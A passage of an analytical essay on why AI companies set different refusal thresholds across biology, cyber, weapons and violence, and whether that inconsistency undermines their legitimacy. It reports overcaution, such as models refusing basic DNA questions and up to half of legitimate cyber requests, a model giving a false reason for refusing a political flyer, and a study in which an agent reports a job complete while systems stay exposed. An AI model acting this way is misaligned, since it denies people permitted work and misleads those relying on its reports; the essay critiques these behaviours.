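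The suit gives OpenAI a reason to contain its agents during testing but little reason to refuse more questions from users. The draft SAFE AI Act would probably have a similar effect. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That description fits the Hugging Face attack, but it fits less well when a model answers a question about viruses and the user later attacks somebody, because the model has taken no action against the victim.

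A separate proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Depending on its details, the act could increase the pressure on companies to refuse users' requests.

### How well the prediction fits

| Harm domain | Risk of successful lawsuits | Strictness that liability predicts | What companies do |
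|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | High: named victims and chat records | Strictest | Ban help with violence; OpenAI also reviews conversations and reports threats |
| Conventional weapons | High after shootings | Strict, even for public information | Answer most questions about guns; OpenAI has new limits for teenagers |
| Cyber | Moderate: businesses can afford to sue, but attackers are hard to trace | Moderate | Anthropic blocks a wide margin of harmless requests |
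| Biology | Low: no known epidemic to sue over, and damages no company could pay | Most lenient | Anthropic uses its strictest filters |

Liability explains OpenAI's recent rules on violence much better than it explains Anthropic's rules on biology. If fear of lawsuits set the thresholds, we would expect loose rules on biology, which is almost the reverse of what Anthropic does. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would do $25 trillion of damage at $10 million per death, and even a company worth $1 trillion could pay only 4% of that. A company might be able to pay for the damage from a smaller attack, but the victims would still have to trace the attack to a model.

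The possibility of lawsuits also did not make most chatbots strict about violence. In late 2025, eight of the ten chatbots in the CCDH test would help a supposed teenager plan an attack. Companies may have underestimated the legal risk before the Tumbler Ridge suits, or judged that better safeguards would cost more than the occasional claim.

### Reputation and fear of regulation

A company can lose customers over a disaster even if no court finds it liable, because customers do not need proof of causation. A dramatic event can also damage trust in all of the company's products. Reputation therefore explains strict biology rules better than liability does. But reputational losses, like liability, cannot exceed what the company is worth, and customers also punish companies for being too strict. Anthropic, for example, faced a backlash when it secretly weakened some of Fable 5's answers.

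Fear of regulation could be a stronger motive, because a government can act before anybody is hurt. In the earlier example, a $50 million filter would save the company only $10 million in lawsuit costs. If the same filter also removed a 1% yearly chance of a government-ordered shutdown that would cost the company $5 billion, it would be worth another $50 million a year, and installing it would become profitable.

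The export controls on Fable 5 show that this threat is real. They took the model offline without a trial or an identified victim, and Anthropic tightened its cyber filter before the model returned. State officials have also applied pressure. The Iowa Attorney General joined a coalition that demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and 21 prosecutors have asked AI companies for rules on firearms.

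Regulation is a weaker explanation for the first biology rules, which companies wrote before American legislators required any. The companies may have hoped to prevent stricter laws by acting early. Their staff may also have wanted to prevent an epidemic, and either motive would have led to much the same rules.

The Tumbler Ridge suits may soon provide a better test of whether fear of lawsuits sets the threshold for violence. If the courts dismiss them and OpenAI then relaxes its limits on weapons information, fear of liability was probably important. If it keeps the limits, reputation, regulation or concern about the harm itself would be a better explanation.

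## Whether inconsistent thresholds undermine legitimacy

A rule-maker is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to set rules for others, and in the sociological sense if the people who live under its rules believe it has that right. *Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an article on political theory, distinguishes the question of why people put up with others' power from the question of whether they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* credits the sociologist Max Weber with a very influential account of the sociological sense.

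Legitimacy can mean that users accept an AI company's policy or that the company has the right to impose it, and a company can have one without the other. If it secretly gave chemists worse answers, they would not complain until they found out, but their silence would not give the company the right to do it. Users can also be furious about a well-justified filter.

Philosophers have mostly asked about the legitimacy of states, which can imprison people. The question also applies to AI companies, even though they can only refuse to help or close an account, and people rarely question a business's right to stop selling a product. More than a billion people use AI, a few companies make the strongest models, and the law mostly leaves those companies to decide what the models refuse. The physician Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic acted voluntarily, without legal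 guardrails, when it blocked five worrying uses of Claude in biology.

The companies' choices also affect people who have never used a chatbot. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, notes in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) that a restriction in an underlying model can carry over into every product other firms build on it.

### The argument from like cases

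The argument that inconsistent thresholds weaken a refusal policy's legitimacy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Legitimate rules treat like cases alike.
2. Two requests are alike if answering them would do the same expected harm and bring the same benefit.
3. Current refusal policies treat some such requests differently.
4. Those policies are therefore less legitimate than they would otherwise be.

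The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart put "treat like cases alike" at the centre of justice in *The Concept of Law* (1961), but argued that the formula is incomplete because any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, so somebody has to decide which similarities matter. He also distinguished applying a law fairly from having a fair law, since officials can apply a cruel law consistently. A classifier that blocks every virology question is impartial in this narrow sense, because it treats a famous scientist and an anonymous teenager the same way. The objection to inconsistent thresholds is that the subject of a question may be a bad reason for treating people differently.

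Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964) describes eight ways a ruler can fail to make law at all. They include keeping the rules secret, contradicting them, changing them constantly, demanding the impossible and enforcing something other than what was announced. In each case, people can't use the rules to guide their behaviour. This matters most when a company closes an account for a violation, because the user must have had a fair chance to comply. It matters less for a filter, since a blocked user may not have broken any rule. But users still need some idea, before starting a long project, of which questions will get an answer.

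In *Law's Empire* (1986), Ronald Dworkin argued that a state should act on one coherent set of principles even when its citizens disagree about which principles are right. He called this virtue integrity. *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism* (Westmoreland, 1991) discusses his example of a "checkerboard" law, in which a country evenly divided over abortion bans it only for women born in odd-numbered years. Each side can say that the compromise prevents some of the injustice it fears, but most people would still reject it. The state would have to endorse a principle to justify one half of the law and reject the same principle to justify the other half.

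A refusal policy would be a checkerboard if a company's biology team distrusted users, its cyber team trusted them, and each team set the rules for its own domain. A policy can be strict about viruses and loose about rifles without this problem if one principle explains both rules.

Westmoreland doubts that integrity adds anything, because ordinary justice already condemns most checkerboard laws. The exception is a state that aims only to minimise the total number of injustices. If a checkerboard law is the best such a state can get, passing it applies a single principle consistently. A company that weighs total harm against total benefit can similarly defend an odd-looking set of rules, but it has to show that no better set was available.

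Dworkin's link between integrity and legitimacy is also weaker for companies than for states. In Waldron's reconstruction of the argument in *The Rise and Decline of Integrity* (2019), a state can legitimately use force only if its citizens have political obligations, which require a genuine community whose members respect the principles behind its earlier decisions. Waldron finds gaps in this argument even for states. A company's customers are hardly a community in Dworkin's sense, and a refusal is not force. Hart's more modest requirement applies to companies more easily, because people can reasonably ask anyone who makes rules for strangers why they treated similar cases differently.

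It is hard to prove that current policies treat equal requests differently across domains, because the available tests don't match requests for both harm and benefit. The evidence is better within a single domain. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), the researcher Bede Constantinides reports that Claude Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA and the meaning of "k-mer", a basic term for a short piece of genetic sequence. In the same week, Opus freely discussed the genomics of disease-causing viruses. No plausible estimate of harm and benefit would justify refusing the basic questions while allowing that discussion.

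Even if every premise is true, inconsistent thresholds only partly undermine a company's legitimacy. A court that gives two identical burglars different sentences treats one of them unfairly, but it keeps its right to punish burglary. Similarly, a company that wrongly blocks a question about k-mers can still be right to refuse help with a nerve agent. But the mistake weakens its claim that users should accept its other, less obvious refusals without an explanation.

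### Objections

Expected harm may leave out something that matters morally. For example, many Americans believe they have a right to defend themselves with a gun, but few people claim a right to grow viruses. A company might also think it worse to write ransomware than to explain how it works, even if both help the attacker equally. These views are reasonable, and they change which cases count as alike, but the company must still treat like cases alike. If it holds that carrying out a harmful step is worse than explaining it, it must also be stricter about designing a toxin than about describing one, and it isn't following that principle if it cites it only to excuse an existing rule.

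A second defence is that uneven protection is better than none. Suppose a biology filter would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year and cost honest users $20 million, and a comparable filter for explosives will take another year to build. Waiting to introduce both at once would cost society a net $80 million. This justifies introducing the filters one at a time, preferably starting where they do the most good. It doesn't justify leaving explosives unfiltered indefinitely, nor does it justify a filter that is too strict, because a biologist whose harmless question is blocked gains nothing from the absence of an explosives filter.

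Companies can also say that inconsistency is unavoidable when separate teams of experts write rules for a fast-changing technology. Mistakes nobody has noticed yet are unavoidable. Consistency over time also matters less than consistency between people. Waldron notes that Dworkin never fully explained why equality requires a state to stand by past decisions it now thinks are wrong. When Anthropic loosened its biology filter in August, it did no injustice to the people it had blocked in June.

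But this excuse covers only differences that are expensive to find, and some are very cheap. Constantinides and a colleague spent $4.59 on computing to compare nine attempts at a biology question, using six models. A company that trains frontier models can afford a proper comparison across domains.

The objection I would expect a company's lawyers to make is that it owes its users much less than a state owes its citizens.

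An AI company uses no force, it can choose its customers, and they can go elsewhere. The nine attempts support this point. Claude Opus 5.5 refused the question, but four open-weight models answered it.

Leaving is harder when no other model is as good, and companies put their strictest filters on their strongest models, which have the fewest alternatives. The companies have also accepted some duties. OpenAI says that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, and to be able to question it. Under the UN's guiding principles on business, which the Oversight Board applies, every company is responsible for respecting human rights, including the right to seek information. None of this entitles everyone to the best model's help with everything, but a company probably does owe its users a reason for treating them differently, and the duty grows as alternatives become scarcer.

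### Three hard cases

A model refuses to help a virologist grow a virus but tells a locksmith how to open a lock without a key. Both skills are useful to criminals. The numbers in the table are invented, and the virology figures come from earlier examples.

| | Virology question | Lock question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of askers who are malicious | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected harm per malicious asker | $10 million | $20 |
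| Expected harm per request | About $300 | About $0.20 |

Under the break-even rule, the company can help the locksmith and refuse the virologist if an answer is worth $10 to each of them. If the virology answer is worth $10,000, the company should help both. The virologist can't fairly complain just because the locksmith got an answer, but can if the company never tried to estimate what virologists lose when it refuses them.

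The refusal that Constantinides describes is harder to defend. The question was about saponin, a soap-like substance that laboratories use to remove human cells from a patient's sample so they can identify the microbes in it. Joshua Quick, the molecular biologist who wrote the question, scored the two best open-model answers at 85% and Claude Opus 5's answer at 75%, according to bede.im. One question scored by one person isn't enough to rank the models. But refusing the question protects almost nobody if an attacker can get an equally good answer elsewhere for a few cents.

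In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, models refused 28.7% of legitimate cyber requests that contained attack vocabulary but did not mention authorisation. They refused 50.0% when the request also mentioned authorisation. A student who honestly explained the task was therefore more likely to be refused, while an attacker could leave out the suspicious words or use a model without safeguards.

Treating a claim of permission as a warning sign could be justified if attackers made the claim more often than defenders. If 40% of attackers and 10% of defenders made it, the claim would multiply the odds that an asker was malicious by four. But attackers can learn to stop making the claim, and the rule would then mostly affect honest people. The problem is worse for autonomous defence agents, whose standing instructions may state that they have authorisation. According to the study, an agent might report the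 job complete while the system remained exposed.

The models in that study date from 2024. Anthropic says its newest cyber safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests than before, partly because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software flaws, though not to write exploits for them. This more permissive rule helps defenders however they word their requests.

A company gives a verified biologist looser safeguards but refuses an equally honest amateur. The company can't observe honesty, but it can observe an employer, a publication record and a laboratory address. States make the same kind of distinction when they require a driving licence, even though some people without one drive well.

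Almost any adult can take a driving test, but trusted access may offer no comparable route to an amateur biologist, who can't easily get an employer. Suppose it costs $50 to check a professional and $2,000 to check an amateur, who would gain $500 from access. Refusing to check the amateur is then consistent with weighing costs and benefits. If the amateur offers to pay the $2,000 and the company still refuses, it needs another reason, such as a higher risk that the check will miss something, to justify making trusted access a privilege of people with the right job.

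### What users think

For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Their views of the authorities' legitimacy depended more on whether they thought the procedures were fair than on whether they got the result they wanted. They cared about a chance to explain themselves, neutral decisions and respectful treatment.

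If the same is true of AI, a user could accept a refusal that comes with a good reason and a way to object. But Tyler's evidence comes from correlations in a survey, and other researchers dispute how strongly fairer treatment causes people to obey the law. A chatbot's refusal is also much less serious than an arrest.

Surveys about AI refusals are less informative. In *AI Ethics and Social Norms* (2025), 63.3% of respondents thought that AI's ability to generate certain content should be restricted. That figure doesn't show whether they would be stricter about viruses or guns, whom they would trust to decide, or whether they would accept the present limits.

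*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that people's judgements about what a model ought to do depended heavily on what they had seen it do. The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in those judgements, compared with 0.04% for the user's intent. This makes it harder to infer a company's right to make rules from users' acceptance of them. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that acceptance doesn't justify power if the power itself produced the acceptance. If users approve of refusals because they are used to them, their approval isn't good evidence that the company's thresholds are right.

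Researchers make more specific complaints. Constantinides objects to refusals of mundane questions and to safeguards whose sensitivity changes even within the same model version. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the launch filter became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. These complaints come from people with a reason to speak up, so they can't show how common the problem is.

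None of these complaints is about stricter limits on biology than on firearms. Most users probably never make that comparison; a virologist, for example, has little reason to ask about rifles. So inconsistency between domains may do little damage to sociological legitimacy, even if it is unfair. Users can notice erratic treatment within a domain much more easily.

### The Oversight Board's test

The Oversight Board directly tested whether models treat like cases alike, though in politics rather than in biology, cyber or weapons. In March 2026 it sent ten models from six companies the same requests about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places, including China and Thailand, actively enforce laws against criticising those in power. The other five, including Chile and the UK, have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The Board repeated each request five times and collected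 13,524 responses. An automated classifier labelled each response as a refusal or compliance, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample.

| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| A critical protest flyer or satirical poem | 14% | 34% |
| An opinion about a leader or institution | 41% | 41% |
| A justification or satire involving violence | 94% | 92% |

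The models treated requests involving violence strictly and almost uniformly, so a model can be both strict and consistent. They were much less consistent about criticism. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, once explaining that its rule covered any political figure "regardless of country". But it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. In Fuller's terms, the model did not apply the rule it had announced.

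A protester in Thailand could go to prison for carrying a flyer that would be legal in Chile, so some extra caution might be justified. The Board replies that its requests came from Australia, but the flyer prompt mentioned a protest in the country concerned. The risk of prison would support a warning more than a refusal, and it can't justify a false explanation.

The study has other limits. The Board switched off the cloud providers' content filters and used developer interfaces, so the results describe the models' own behaviour more than what people see in an app. The study also can't identify the cause of the differences. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate despite being one of the permissive places. Some figures for individual models conflict, so the overall averages are safer to use than the model rankings. For example, Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for critical material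 according to the text, but 25% of those about Taiwan according to a table.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is for companies to publish their reasons for the threshold in each domain. A useful explanation would include the company's estimates for the break-even rule and the evidence that would lead it to change the threshold. OpenAI argues that a public document helps people tell whether a behaviour is intended, and that published rules force a company to make changes openly. It also admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec and that the document leaves out some internal policy distinctions.

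The reasons for a refusal have to come from the company, because a model's own explanation may be wrong. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals were about the length of the text, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. It describes some of the models' reasons as dubious. The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer. In 2024, Meta began giving users similar notices about removed posts, so this is feasible on a large scale.

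A company that publishes its reasons is still judging its own thresholds. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) calls for governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds for intolerable risks, as independent institutions do for food and medicines. It cites a survey in which AI experts rated such thresholds highly but commented that their effectiveness might depend on legitimate third parties choosing them.

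An outside body with no product to sell could apply one standard to every company, but it could also repeat the industry's omissions if it used the same list of dangers. Newman and colleagues propose thresholds in eight categories, including CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and discrimination, but none specifically for firearms or ordinary violence. The outside body's thresholds would also apply to whole models, so companies would still decide how to treat individual questions.

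Appeals would help people whom a filter wrongly blocks. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, the stricter classifier blocked 500 harmless requests and 9 malicious ones. Suppose everyone appeals, and reviewers approve 80% of the harmless requests and 10% of the malicious ones.

| Policy | Harmless requests still blocked | Malicious requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Looser classifier, no appeals | 100 | 3 |
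| Stricter classifier, no appeals | 500 | 1 |
| Stricter classifier with appeals | 100 | 1.9 |

With these numbers, the strict filter with appeals blocks no more honest users than the looser filter and answers fewer malicious requests. The company would have to review 509 appeals for every 10,000 sensitive requests, which would be slow and expensive if people did it. A defender responding to an attack couldn't wait for the result. Appeals are more practical for closed accounts and for whole types of request, where one decision can help thousands of people.

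Inconsistent thresholds matter most when a company acts on suspicion, as Anthropic did with the biologists in its September report. A scientist who means no harm should have a chance to explain.

Independent auditors could check what users can't see. They could send matched requests from different domains, examine the classifiers' rules and cut-offs, and compare the company's stated reasons with its records. Auditors can find that a company has broken its own rules, or that two of its rules conflict, but they would still need a standard chosen by somebody else to weigh the value of a drug discovery against a small risk of an epidemic.

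Companies can object that openness helps attackers, which is a good reason to keep exact cut-offs, detection methods and known weaknesses secret. Someone who knows where a classifier starts blocking can write a request that falls just below the cut-off, and a detailed rulebook could show which disguises work. Attackers can learn some of this by trial and error, but repeated attempts take time and may get their accounts closed.

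The risk that attackers will exploit exact thresholds is a poor reason to keep the rest of a refusal policy secret. Tax authorities publish the tax rules without revealing exactly what triggers an investigation. An AI company could similarly publish its reasons, the kinds of request it restricts and how often it blocks harmless ones, and show the exact thresholds only to auditors bound to confidentiality. An attacker would learn little from knowing that a company blocks virology requests because it fears an epidemic, but a virologist could check whether the company had considered the value of vaccines.
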